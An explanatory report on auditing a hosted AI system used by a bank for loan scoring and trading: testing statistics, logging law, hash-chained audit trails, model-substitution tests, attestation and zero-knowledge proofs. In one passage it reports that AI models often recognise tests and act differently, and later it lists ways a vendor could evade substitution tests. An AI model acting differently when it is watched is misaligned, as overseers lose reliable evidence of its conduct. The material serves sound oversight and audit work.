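The bank cannot calculate a fingerprint of the hosted model because it never has the file. The vendor could publish one, but the bank would have to trust that it came from the model that scored its applicants. A fingerprint of the model would also not cover the router, the planner's instructions or the output filter, any of which could change a score. Some vendors let customers request a dated version of a model. This means fewer changes, but the customer still has to trust the vendor that the version is the same. Outsiders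 can sometimes detect a swapped model through statistical tests on its answers, but this is weaker evidence than a matching fingerprint.

A slot machine is also much easier to test. The player can do only a few things, and a mathematician can calculate the expected payout from the code. A loan applicant can write almost anything on a form, so the bank has to test a sample of applications and draw conclusions about the rest.

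### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the bank sends the hosted system 3,000 test requests and finds no failures. If the system fails at a rate *p*, the chance that 3,000 independent requests all succeed is (1 − *p*)^3000. That chance is just under 5% at a failure rate of 0.1%, and lower still at higher failure rates. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit.

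At 200,000 requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean about 200 failures a day. This is an upper bound, and the real number could be zero. But the tests cannot reliably distinguish a perfect system from one that fails 20 times a day, because the second would pass all 3,000 tests about 74% of the time. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the bank would need to run about 600,000 tests without a failure, as many as the requests the system receives in three days. If one of the original 3,000 tests had failed, the upper bound would be about 316 failures a day.

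The calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the requests the system will receive in use. Test cases written by engineers tend to be tidier than real applications. Even a random sample contains few unusual cases. If one applicant in 500 has income from abroad, a sample of 3,000 will include about six of them. Six successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in that group, so the system could pass the test and still often be wrong about these applicants. The bank can deliberately test more applicants from an unusual group, but only if it has thought of that group. In real use, some people also look for weak points, and a fraudster who finds one kind of application that the system wrongly approves will send it many times.

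The tests must also be independent. A bank might produce its 3,000 requests by taking 100 applications and rewording each one 30 times. If the rewordings of an application nearly always succeed or fail together, the bank has in effect run only 100 tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3%, or nearly 6,000 failures a day. Failures in real use can also cluster, so an average of 200 a day can describe the risk poorly. A trading system might work for months and then mishandle thousands of orders within an hour because they all arrive in the same falling market.

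Someone also has to recognise a failure. This is easy when the system tries to sell 200,000 shares instead of 20,000. It is much harder when an applicant scores 612, since nobody knows the correct score and the bank may wait years to see whether the person repays. The bank can test for some errors without knowing the correct score, for example by changing only the applicant's name and checking that the score stays the same. The 0.1% bound covers only the kinds of failure that the bank's checks can detect.

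Finally, the system must stay the same, because the evidence from earlier tests may no longer apply after a material change. A cautious bank would then start counting again from zero. Repeating the tests is a modest burden, since 3,000 requests are only 1.5% of a day's traffic. Most of the work is judging the answers. A bank that can automate the judging could rerun its tests every night, which would handle unannounced changes better than one large test before launch.

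### Variation between runs, and systems that recognise a test

Even an unchanged model may answer the same request differently each time, because language models usually choose each word with some randomness. Turning the randomness off does not always make the answers identical, since the servers process many customers' requests together and this can slightly change the arithmetic. If the bank tests each application once, its estimate of the average failure rate is still valid, because the random sample includes this variation. But the bank learns little about how consistently the system treats any one person. If the system gives an applicant a wrong score one time in ten, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the error. The bank would need to run that application 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

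A product can also behave differently because it recognises the test. From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. The cars ran their full emissions controls during a test but reduced them on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. The laboratory results were accurate but did not show how the cars behaved on the road. Checking fingerprints would not have revealed the problem, since the cars on the road contained the same software as those that had passed.

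Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The deception began to emerge when researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Researchers have found that recent AI models can also often recognise when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

The bank could copy the road test by mixing invented loan applications with real ones, sending them from the same account and at the normal times of day. The invented applications would have to look realistic, because a round-number income and a placeholder address could give the test away. Share orders are harder to test because the bank cannot send fake orders to a real exchange. It could let the hosted system set the size, price and timing of an order, then hold the order back in its own trading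 software. The bank would then have to simulate the exchange's confirmation of a sale, and a poor simulation could also reveal the test.

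## What must be recorded, by whom and for how long?

Testing covers only the requests that the bank chooses to send. When a real applicant complains about a refusal, or a client asks why 20,000 shares sold so badly, somebody needs records made at the time to work out what the system did that day. Trading firms already keep detailed records of this kind. The AI Act will require logs for high-risk AI too, but it mostly lets the provider decide what they contain. Many of the most useful facts about a hosted system also exist only on the vendor's servers.

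### What trading firms record

RTS 6 requires high-frequency traders to record the details of every order immediately after sending it, in a fixed format, and to keep the records for five years. The bank places too few orders to count as one, but MiFIR, another EU law, requires every investment firm to keep data on its orders and transactions for five years. Exchanges must do the same for the orders they receive.

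Under RTS 6, a firm must also be able to identify the algorithm behind each order, and the trader, desk or client responsible. Firms do this by giving each algorithm a code that appears in the order records. An investigator can check the code against the firm's log of software changes. Suppose an odd order went out at 14:03 under the code for algorithm 7, and the log shows that a new version of algorithm 7 went live at 13:50 and names the two people who wrote and approved it. The investigator then knows that the new version is a possible cause and whom to interview about it. With a hosted system, one code would probably stand for the vendor's whole service, so it would narrow the search much less.

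Investigators often need to merge records from several firms, so the firms' clocks have to agree. If a bank's clock ran two seconds fast, the merged record could show an exchange filling an order before the bank had sent it. EU rules let a high-frequency trader's clock differ from international standard time by at most 100 microseconds. The limit is one millisecond for other automated trading and one second for trades that people agree by voice.

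In the United States, SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep order records for at least three years and their main ledgers for at least six. A broker must store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite or, since 2023, in a system that keeps a time-stamped history of every change and deletion. Outside companies that hold a broker's records must state to the SEC in writing that the records belong to the broker and promise not to obstruct access to them. This requirement would help with auditing a hosted AI system only if the law treated the vendor's internal logs as the broker's records, which it probably does not.

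Even under strict rules, records omit business done outside the recording system. From December 2021 to late 2024, the SEC fined more than 100 firms a total of over $2 billion, largely because their staff discussed business in private messages that the firms did not archive.

### A second record that the firm does not control

RTS 6 also requires reconciliation, in which a trading firm compares its own logs with information about the same events from exchanges, brokers and clearing firms. The firm must do this in real time where those parties supply the information in real time.

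Suppose the bank's log shows that it split the client's sale into 40 orders of 500 shares, but the exchange recorded 41. The mismatch does not prove which record is wrong, but it gives the bank a reason to investigate. If the bank's software sent one order without logging it, the bank could not have found the error from its own log alone. Reconciliation also makes cheating harder, because a firm that wanted to hide an order would have to alter the exchange's records as well. It does not catch a mistake that both sides recorded accurately, such as the erroneous orders that Citigroup sent to exchanges in May 2022.

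The United States applies the same idea to the whole market. After the 2010 crash, officials needed almost five months to publish their account of one afternoon's trading. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which created the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database to which brokers and exchanges report each step an order goes through, usually by the next morning. The database links the sender's report to the receiver's, which exposes any order that one firm reports sending but nobody reports receiving.

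In November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Firms would still report substantially the same data, but the SEC would take over the Consolidated Audit Trail database from 29 exchanges and associations and pay for it with money from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The industry group SIFMA supports the plan, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

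The bank and its AI vendor could reconcile their records too. If the bank recorded sending 200,000 requests in a day and the vendor recorded receiving 199,998, both would want to know what happened to the other two. But they can reconcile only records of what passes between their systems. The router chooses a model within the vendor's systems, so no one else has a record of that choice.

### What flight recorders add to the comparison

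An airliner carries one recorder for flight data, such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls, and another for sound in the cockpit. They help investigators understand an accident afterwards. Under international rules, the investigation aims to prevent further accidents rather than to assign blame. Government investigators read the recorders, so they do not have to trust the airline to report what is on them.

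A retention period has to allow for people who do not yet realise that they need the record. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may take months to suspect that something went wrong. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight, and investigators got no cockpit audio from the accident because the recorder kept only the last two hours and nobody switched it off in time after the landing. Congress passed a law later that year requiring recorders that keep 25 hours.

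A recorder can also fail along with the machine it monitors. Both recorders on a Jeju Air plane that crashed in South Korea in December 2024 stopped about four minutes before impact. An AI vendor that runs its logging software on the same servers as the model takes a similar risk.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act: AI system logging* (2025), an article by the German electrical engineering association, explains that the logs should help to detect risks and significant modifications, let the provider follow the system's performance after sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. The Act lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Those systems must log when each use began and ended,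 which database they searched, which inputs produced a match and who checked the result. The provider of a loan-scoring system has no such list and must decide which events matter.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the provider's duty, which refers to Article 19 for details, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page contains the deployer's. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A bank must keep them as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, which may mean several years. The 2026 amendments do not seem to have changed these rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, lists eleven changes to the Act, none of them to logging.

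"Under their control" is a significant limit for a hosted system. If the vendor is the provider, it must keep its internal logs for at least six months, and a national authority can demand them with a reasoned request, but the bank has no equivalent right. The vendor's instructions must explain, where relevant, how a deployer can collect and interpret logs, but that helps only with logs the product lets the deployer see.

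The gap is wider if the bank has turned a general-purpose system into a loan scorer and so become the provider itself. The Article 19 duty to keep logs then falls on the bank, which does not control the vendor's internal logs. The vendor is no longer the provider of a high-risk system, so it may have no duty under that article to keep them. A careful bank would require the vendor by contract to do so.

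Six months is also short for lending. If an applicant is refused a loan in January and first hears in September that others had similar trouble, the vendor may already have lawfully deleted its logs. Many deployers may not meet even the minimum. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of log retention as one of the gaps.

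### Two unfinished standards

Standards bodies are writing more detailed instructions. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it for the AI Act. By June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out to national bodies for comment, according to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*. The German standards institute still lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a project on its page *Artificial intelligence*. The European committee CEN gives mid-2027 as the publication date for both standards.

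The text of the European draft may not change much before then. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies responsible, decided that an AI standard could skip its formal vote after a positive round of comments, which they would then address in the next version. A company that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the matching part of the law. The first such standard for high-risk AI, cited in October 2026, covers quality management (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*), but no logging standard has been cited yet.

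The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, on CEN's *Artificial intelligence* page, describes what a log entry can contain: the time, the component or person that produced the entry, a code for the type of event, the data itself and the event's severity. Normal operation, automatic monitoring or human intervention can each trigger an entry. The provider must document why it chose those events, how accurate the timestamps are, and what happens when the log's memory fills up. According to VDE's summary, entries on errors should also include retries and fallbacks, which existing tools often omit.

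The draft is much less specific than the trading rules. Its timestamps need an accuracy "appropriate" to the event, whereas EU trading rules set a limit in microseconds. Providers must choose which events to log according to risk, so two vendors could keep quite different logs and both comply. One reason for this flexibility is that a system that scores loans and one that monitors factory sensors produce different events. The draft also states that developers cannot fully know what they will need to log until a system is running.

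The European draft, available in part on CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, includes in its definition of an event an expected change that does not happen, so an approval that never came could count. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. For some loan decisions, that could take far longer than six months.

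The same draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition and still be of little use to the applicant who scored 612, who wants to know whether her score was right.

### An audit trail that includes the approvals

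*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record that starts long before the system receives its first loan application. Its main criticism is that software logs usually contain technical facts but omit who approved a change and on what conditions, so people have to search old emails for that information.

Their trail begins with the training data, including its sources, licences and versions, and the training settings. When a company chooses a model to build on, it records the exact version, the restrictions on use and the person responsible. If it adapts the model, it records the new data or instructions, the test results and the decision to release. At deployment it records which version went live, where, with which prompts, tools and filters, and who may change or withdraw it. Once the system is running, the company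 adds data about requests, blocked answers, incidents and repairs. It records approvals, waivers of normal controls and formal statements of compliance in the same sequence as the technical events, so an auditor can see, for instance, that a change went live two days before anybody approved it.

To make tampering visible, each record contains a fingerprint calculated from its own content and the fingerprint of the record before it. If someone changes the score in record 50 from 612 to 640, the stored fingerprint no longer matches the content. If they also correct the fingerprint of record 50, record 51 stops matching, and each further correction breaks the next record until the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every fingerprint from record 50 onward, so an outsider needs further proof that the log is unaltered.

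Ojewale and colleagues built part of this as a small open-source program. It attaches to common software for training and serving models with a few lines of code, records approvals that staff type in, and reports the first point at which the chain of fingerprints breaks. This shows the design can work with ordinary tools. They describe the extra effort as modest but publish no measurements of speed or storage, and they did not try the program in a real company or with auditors. They also left out confidentiality, which a bank would have to address. Their examples, such as a bank's mortgage chatbot recommending an unsuitable product, are hypothetical.

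The design assumes that several companies will contribute. A vendor that refuses to share its raw logs would still need to cooperate, but it could publish just a signed reference to an entry and a few harmless fields, such as the model version, so that an auditor can check that different companies' records are consistent.

### One loan decision as a log entry

The table shows a possible log entry for one decision in the bank example. The names and values are invented. If the vendor reports the values that only it can fill in, the bank can keep a copy of them.

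| Field | Sample value | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Time the bank sent the request | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07.318 UTC | Bank |
| Application | No. 20817, with a pointer to the stored form | Bank |
| Fingerprint of the request | 9f3c… | Bank; vendor can confirm it |
| Model requested | Scorer, version of 1 February 2028 | Bank |
| Model that answered | Scorer Small, version of 9 March 2028 | Vendor only |
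| Reason for the router's choice | Usage limit reached | Vendor only |
| Planner's instructions | Version 41 | Vendor only |
| Income calculator | Input €3,150 a month; result €880 affordable | Whoever runs the tool |
| Output filter | Blocked first draft, passed second | Vendor only |
| Randomness settings and seed | 0.7; seed 58213 | Vendor; bank can fill in any it chose itself |
| Score returned | 612 | Bank; vendor can confirm it |
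| Bank's minimum score | 620, approved by credit committee on 3 January | Bank |
| Decision | Refused; loan officer 118 confirmed at 11:05 | Bank |
| Fingerprint of previous entry | 41be… | Bank, for its own log |

The bank can show from its own fields that it sent the application, received a score of 612, applied an approved minimum of 620 and had a person confirm the refusal 23 minutes later. A supervisor who saw only those fields would probably find nothing wrong. The two facts most worth investigating are in the vendor's fields. The score came from a different model than the one the bank requested, and the filter had rejected a first draft. The entry does not include the draft's contents, so somebody would have to ask for them.

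### Why the entry does not explain the score

Even a complete entry does not show why the score was 612 rather than 640. It establishes that a smaller model answered, but not that the larger one would have scored the applicant higher. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their trail can establish the order of events but does not show that one event caused another.

The vendor could also store the model's written reasoning. That might help an investigator find an obvious mistake, such as a misread salary. It would not be enough to establish why the model gave its answer, because experiments have shown that a model's stated reasons can leave out things that changed the answer.

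Applicants may have a right to more than a list of events. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the scoring company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. A bank that sent an applicant the whole table above would probably not meet this requirement, although it would need many of the same facts to write an adequate explanation.

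An obvious next step is to run the application again and see what happens. Trading rules require a firm's surveillance software to be able to replay past orders and transactions, but this means playing back recorded market data without making the algorithm decide again.

To repeat the loan decision exactly, the vendor would need the same model, router and instructions, the same answer from the income calculator and the same random choices. The vendor may have retired the model by then. Recording the seed, the number that determines the random choices, is not always enough, since a model's answers can vary even with the randomness turned off. A fingerprint can only confirm that a surviving copy of an input is the right one, so it cannot be used to rebuild a missing input.

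If the old version still exists, repeating the request many times is more informative than trying to reproduce a single run. Suppose the vendor reruns the application 100 times on that version, and 34 of the scores are 620 or higher. The refusal then depended partly on chance, which no log of the original decision could have shown. Rerunning the application as many times on the larger model would show how much the router's choice mattered. If the vendor has deleted the old version, the reruns will test a system that never scored this applicant.

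### Privacy and promises to keep nothing

The most useful log for an auditor contains the applicant's income, address and family circumstances, but the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, bars firms from keeping personal data longer than they need it. It also lets people ask for their data to be erased, unless another law requires the firm to keep it. Both rules conflict with a chain of fingerprints, because deleting an old record breaks the chain.

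Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting only fingerprints and edited summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller records kept under stricter control. The bank can then delete an application form when its retention period ends and leave the chain intact. But the fingerprint itself may reveal some of the data. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer could calculate a fingerprint for each one almost instantly and see which matched. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before calculating the fingerprint, and deleting that number along with the form. After the deletion, an auditor can still see that the decision took place but can no longer check whether the score was reasonable.

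Under some contracts, the vendor deletes its copy much sooner. OpenAI, Anthropic and other vendors offer some business customers terms under which they generally do not store requests or answers after replying. Banks have good reasons to want this, since a vendor cannot leak data it no longer has or be ordered by a court to hand it over. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The order lasted until that September and did not affect business customers with a no-retention agreement.

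Under such an agreement, the bank's log is the only copy of the exchange, so it cannot be checked against another record. If a client disputes what the system recommended, the bank will have to rely on a record that it wrote and could have changed. If the vendor is also the provider of a high-risk system, it will have to reconcile the agreement with its own duty to keep logs, perhaps by recording events without the applicant's data.

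Most of the fields that only the vendor can fill in contain little or nothing about the applicant. The vendor could return the model's name, the reason for the routing decision, the version of the instructions and the filter's action with the score, and the bank could store them beside the application. The vendor could then delete its copies of the application and the score, as promised. However, the vendor might object that these fields reveal how its product works, and the bank would have no independent record against which to check the vendor's account.

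## How can an outsider check that a vendor's records are true?

If the vendor returns the fields that only it can fill in, the bank still has to decide whether to believe them. Outsiders can check a vendor's account with cryptographic commitments, statistical tests, attestation by secure hardware, or mathematical proofs that a given model produced a given output. Only the statistical tests work without the vendor's help.

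### Paying for hidden work

Sun and colleagues study services that charge for internal steps but return only the final output. They measured four of OpenAI's reasoning models and found 25 to 46 hidden reasoning tokens for every answer token. Even at the lower ratio, customers never see about 96% of the tokens they pay for.

Sun and colleagues identify two risks. In quantity inflation, the vendor reports more tokens or tool calls than it used, or pads the work with steps that add nothing. In quality downgrade, the vendor charges for the promised model or tool but uses a cheaper one, or makes up a tool's result without running the tool. They argue that vendors have an incentive to do these things, but offer no evidence that any particular vendor has.

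Suppose a loan application takes 1,000 hidden tokens, which cost 10 cents on the promised model (ignoring the vendor's normal profit). The vendor reports 1,500 tokens and uses a model that costs 4 cents per 1,000. The bank then pays 15 cents, including 5 cents for tokens that were never used, and the work costs the vendor only 4 cents. The cheaper model may also change the applicant's score.

Sun and colleagues propose an auditing framework with three layers. The first is the vendor's ordinary service, in which models generate tokens, agents exchange messages and tools run, all under the vendor's control. In the second layer, the vendor turns a record of this work into commitments as soon as the task ends. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of data, published early so that anyone can detect later changes to the data. The vendor keeps the reasoning and the call logs confidential.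 If several agents worked on the task, their commitments go into a shared ledger that is hard to tamper with, such as a blockchain. In the third layer, an auditor uses the commitments to check token counts, model identity or tool use, and reports to the customer, who never sees the internal steps. The auditor can also use other methods, including statistical tests and secure hardware.

The framework is only a proposal. Apart from counting tokens, Sun and colleagues tested one idea, predicting how many hidden tokens a request should need and comparing the prediction with the bill. They trained small neural networks on published reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1, giving them only the lengths of the prompt and the answer. Across four kinds of task, only 20 to 29% of the predictions came within 25% of the true number. A customer relying on them could not have told a moderately padded bill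 from an accurate one. A predictor given the text itself might do better.

### How a commitment works

A vendor that controls the whole log can rewrite it even if the entries are linked by a chain of fingerprints, like the one in Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail. Publishing the last fingerprint early solves this problem. Suppose the vendor's log for one loan application has five chained entries, and that night the vendor sends the bank only the fifth fingerprint, which begins with 7be2.

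Months later, the applicant complains, and the vendor changes entry 3 to make the income calculator's result look more reasonable. This breaks every later link. The vendor can recalculate the links, but the new fifth fingerprint will not match the one the bank received. The bank cannot read the log from its fingerprint, but it can tell that the vendor's current log differs from the one the vendor committed to. Nobody knows a practical way to find different content that gives the same modern 64-character fingerprint.

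A long chain is slow to check, because an auditor who wants to verify entry 3 of a million has to recalculate every later link. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised a tree structure that is faster to check. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, the vendor calculates a fingerprint for each entry, then one for each pair of fingerprints, which leaves 524,288. It keeps pairing the results until, after 20 rounds, a single fingerprint remains. The vendor publishes this fingerprint, called the root.

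To show that an entry is in the log, the vendor gives the auditor the entry and 20 fingerprints, starting with that of the other entry in its pair, then that of the neighboring pair, and so on up the tree. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result equals the root. The fingerprints take up 640 bytes in total, and the other entries stay confidential. Doubling the length of the log adds one more fingerprint.

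The technique is well established in web security. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has required newly issued website security certificates to appear in public logs built on such trees. The logs have to be public because a secret root is much less useful. An AI vendor could keep two versions of its log and send one root to the bank and another to the supervisor. They would discover this only if they compared roots or if the vendor had to publish a single root. The vendor also has to publish before it knows which entries will matter, because if it publishes only once a year, it has up to a year to alter entries first.

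### The completeness problem

A commitment proves that nobody has altered the recorded entries since the vendor published the fingerprint, but not that the entries were true when the vendor wrote them or that the vendor recorded every event. If a small model scored the application but the log names a large one, the tree preserves the false entry. If the filter rejected a draft and no software recorded it, no link breaks, because there was never an entry to remove. Numbering the entries would expose a later deletion but not an event that never received a number.

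A vendor can also pass the check with padded output. Sun and colleagues point out that it can generate useless tokens before it makes the commitment, which will then record them accurately.

A missing entry can be detected only if somebody other than the vendor knows that the event happened. The bank knows which requests it sent, so it can compare its own records with the vendor's. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes a stricter form of this comparison for billing. The audit matches each request that the vendor visibly accepted with exactly one receipt, which exposes any request with no receipt or with two, and then recalculates the bill. But the bank cannot see what the router or the filter accepts. For work inside the vendor's system, the proposal therefore relies on proofs or secure hardware to tie the reported usage to what actually ran.

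Another approach is to allow an action only if it has been logged. If the income calculator runs on the bank's computers, the bank can refuse any call without a receipt from the log. The vendor could build the same rule into its own tools and filter, but the bank would then need evidence that the vendor's software contains the rule.

### Testing which model answers

Statistical tests rely on differences in word choice between models. An auditor sends requests to the service and compares the answers with what the promised model would be expected to write. A good test has a high detection rate, which is how often it catches a vendor using a different model, and a low false-alarm rate, which is how often it wrongly flags an honest vendor.

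The first thorough comparison, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), had discouraging results. It looked mainly at compressed models, which store each number less precisely to save money. Trained classifiers told a model's answers from those of its compressed version only about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Exam questions helped little, since Llama 3 70B answered 78.2% of one general-knowledge test correctly and its compressed version 77.8%. Asking the model its name also failed, because a vendor can use a hidden instruction to make it give another. The most promising method compared the overall distribution of answers, but it did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed model.

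Later tests score each answer using the auditor's own copy of the model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each of 100 ordinary prompts to the service once and generate 100 answers to each prompt on their own copy. They rank the service's answer among those 100 by how unexpected its words are. If both models are the same, the ranks spread evenly from bottom to top. The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 5% and varied the share of substituted answers from none to all. On average, the test detected between 39% and 64% of substitutions by heavily compressed models. For lightly compressed versions of two of the three models, it detected about 5%, which is no better than chance.

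Honest vendors run the same model with different settings, such as more randomness, and this can look like substituting another model. The test in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because a different setting shifts all the answers a little, while an occasional substitute produces a few very odd ones. It corrects for the general shift, then counts the answers that the testers' own copy of the model would still be extremely unlikely to give. On 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rates were at most 6.9%. With 200 requests, of which a substitute answered 10%, the detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. An adapted version of Zhu and colleagues' test, calibrated for the same range of honest settings, detected none of the substitutions they tried it on. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to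 eight minutes on one graphics processor.

The test had one serious failure. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and writing long answers, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. An older release is also a fairly likely substitute.

These tests need a model that the auditor can download, and the bank's vendor probably keeps its model private. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test that needs only sample answers from a trusted source. The auditor asks the service for random numbers and strings, which language models produce with characteristic biases. With 80 queries and 30% of requests going to the wrong model, the test detected 85% of substitutions at a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These results cover 218 of the 272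 pairs of models examined. The other 54 pairs, many of them closely related models, were too hard to tell apart.

Rarer substitutions take more queries to detect. If only one answer in 20 comes from the wrong model, most answers contain no evidence of it. In a separate analysis of clearly different models, about 8 queries were enough when 40% of requests went to the wrong model, and about 64 when 5% did. Halving the share roughly doubled the number of queries needed. For very similar models, halving the share quadruples the number, and the test soon becomes impractical.

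### What the tests have found

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 services from three resellers that offer access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Eleven of the 24 failed an identity test. Two of the resellers sold a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small free model. In trials where the researchers knew the true model, the same test wrongly flagged 3% of genuine services and missed 5% of substitutions. A second test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. The result is good evidence about three obscure resellers but little evidence about a developer that sells its own model under contract to a bank.

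The same study found a problem that an identity test cannot catch. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the test at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% when the researchers bought access from Google. They suspect that the resellers were using the real model but had cut back its reasoning to save money.

The bank may care less about the model's name than about whether the service has changed since it passed the bank's tests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, note that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded up to 16% of requests to one model and went undetected for weeks. Their method compares a service's current answers with its earlier ones, so it needs no copy of the model. With randomness turned off, they look for prompts where the model scores two possible first words almost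 equally. A tiny change in the model breaks this near-tie, and one of the words disappears from the answers.

They monitored 53 services for 23 days, sending up to five such prompts three times a day, and found eight lasting changes. The provider's public change log confirmed one. Checking every hour would cost about 52 cents per service per year. In a wider search, they found no suitable prompts for about a fifth of services. Some interfaces also report the probability of each word. Using these probabilities, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could detect a single step of extra training (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Neither method shows whether a change is harmful, so the bank would have to rerun its own tests to find out.

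A determined vendor can defeat statistical tests by swapping in another model only rarely, choosing a substitute closely related to the promised model, or handling requests differently when they look like tests. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary prompts to make their test harder to recognise, but they did not try it against a vendor that knew how it worked.

A test with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, run every night, would flag an honest vendor about six times a year, so the bank would have to treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions rather than as proof of a breach. If the vendor openly uses a router, answers from several models are part of the service, and a test can establish a breach only if the contract specifies which models may answer.

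### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run software in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys the machine's operator never has. When the software starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation. The bank's software can check the signature, compare the fingerprint with an approved one, and only then send the loan application. This process is the closest a hosted system comes to the check gambling inspectors make on a slot machine.

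An attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded software with a particular fingerprint. It covers the model only if the fingerprint also covers the model file, or if the software checks that file before using it. The same goes for anything the software fetches later, such as new instructions for the planner. Somebody must also read the approved software, since a valid fingerprint proves only that the program is running, even if it was designed to deceive. Cai and colleagues conclude that the software around the model would need to be open source.

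Attestation can narrow the completeness problem in a way that commitments cannot. Suppose an auditor has read the filter's code and confirmed that it writes a log entry whenever it blocks a draft. To leave out the entry, the vendor would have to run different code, which would have a different fingerprint. This works only for software inside the sealed area, and only if the vendor cannot discard the entry on its way out. Adding each entry to a chain before the answer leaves would make it possible to detect a discarded entry.

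The bank no longer has to trust the vendor's honesty, but it has to trust the chip maker's design and anyone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers showed that a person with such access could attach a device costing under $1,000 to the server's memory, extract secret keys and forge attestations. The attack, named TEE.fail, worked against current Intel and AMD processors, whose makers do not promise protection against physical attacks. It would be hard for an outside thief but much easier for the vendor whose records the bank wants to check, if that vendor owns its servers.

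The protection now causes only a small loss of speed. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. With a good configuration, the machine produced about 1 to 3% less text with the protection on. The upper figure comes from a model with 229 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, running on eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. With standard software and poor settings, the loss was 30 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they tested only how much the protection slows the machine, not whether it works. On the older H100 processor, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4 to 8%.

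Apple has used a version of this approach since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for an iPhone. The phone sends a request only to a server that attests to running software listed in a public log. Apple introduced the system to protect users' privacy, and it shows that attestation can work in a mass-market product. However, Apple both makes the chips and runs the service, so users still have to trust Apple.

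### Proofs that a model produced an output

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a statement is true without learning anything else. For a hosted model, the statement is roughly "the model with this fingerprint, given this loan application, returns 612". The vendor first publishes the fingerprint, a cryptographic commitment to the model's parameters. It then computes a proof for each answer, which the bank can check without having the model or repeating the calculation. Broadly, the vendor turns the model's arithmetic into equations, and the bank's software checks them at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

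The bank has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but it does not have to trust a chip maker. It also has to know that the commitment belongs to the right model. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, checks the commitment against the announced model separately from the calculation. If the proofs refer to a model with a different fingerprint from the one the bank's auditor tested, they may still be valid, but the test results may be irrelevant. A proof also does not show that 612 was a fair score. And the vendor can produce a proof for the final answer without mentioning a draft that the filter rejected.

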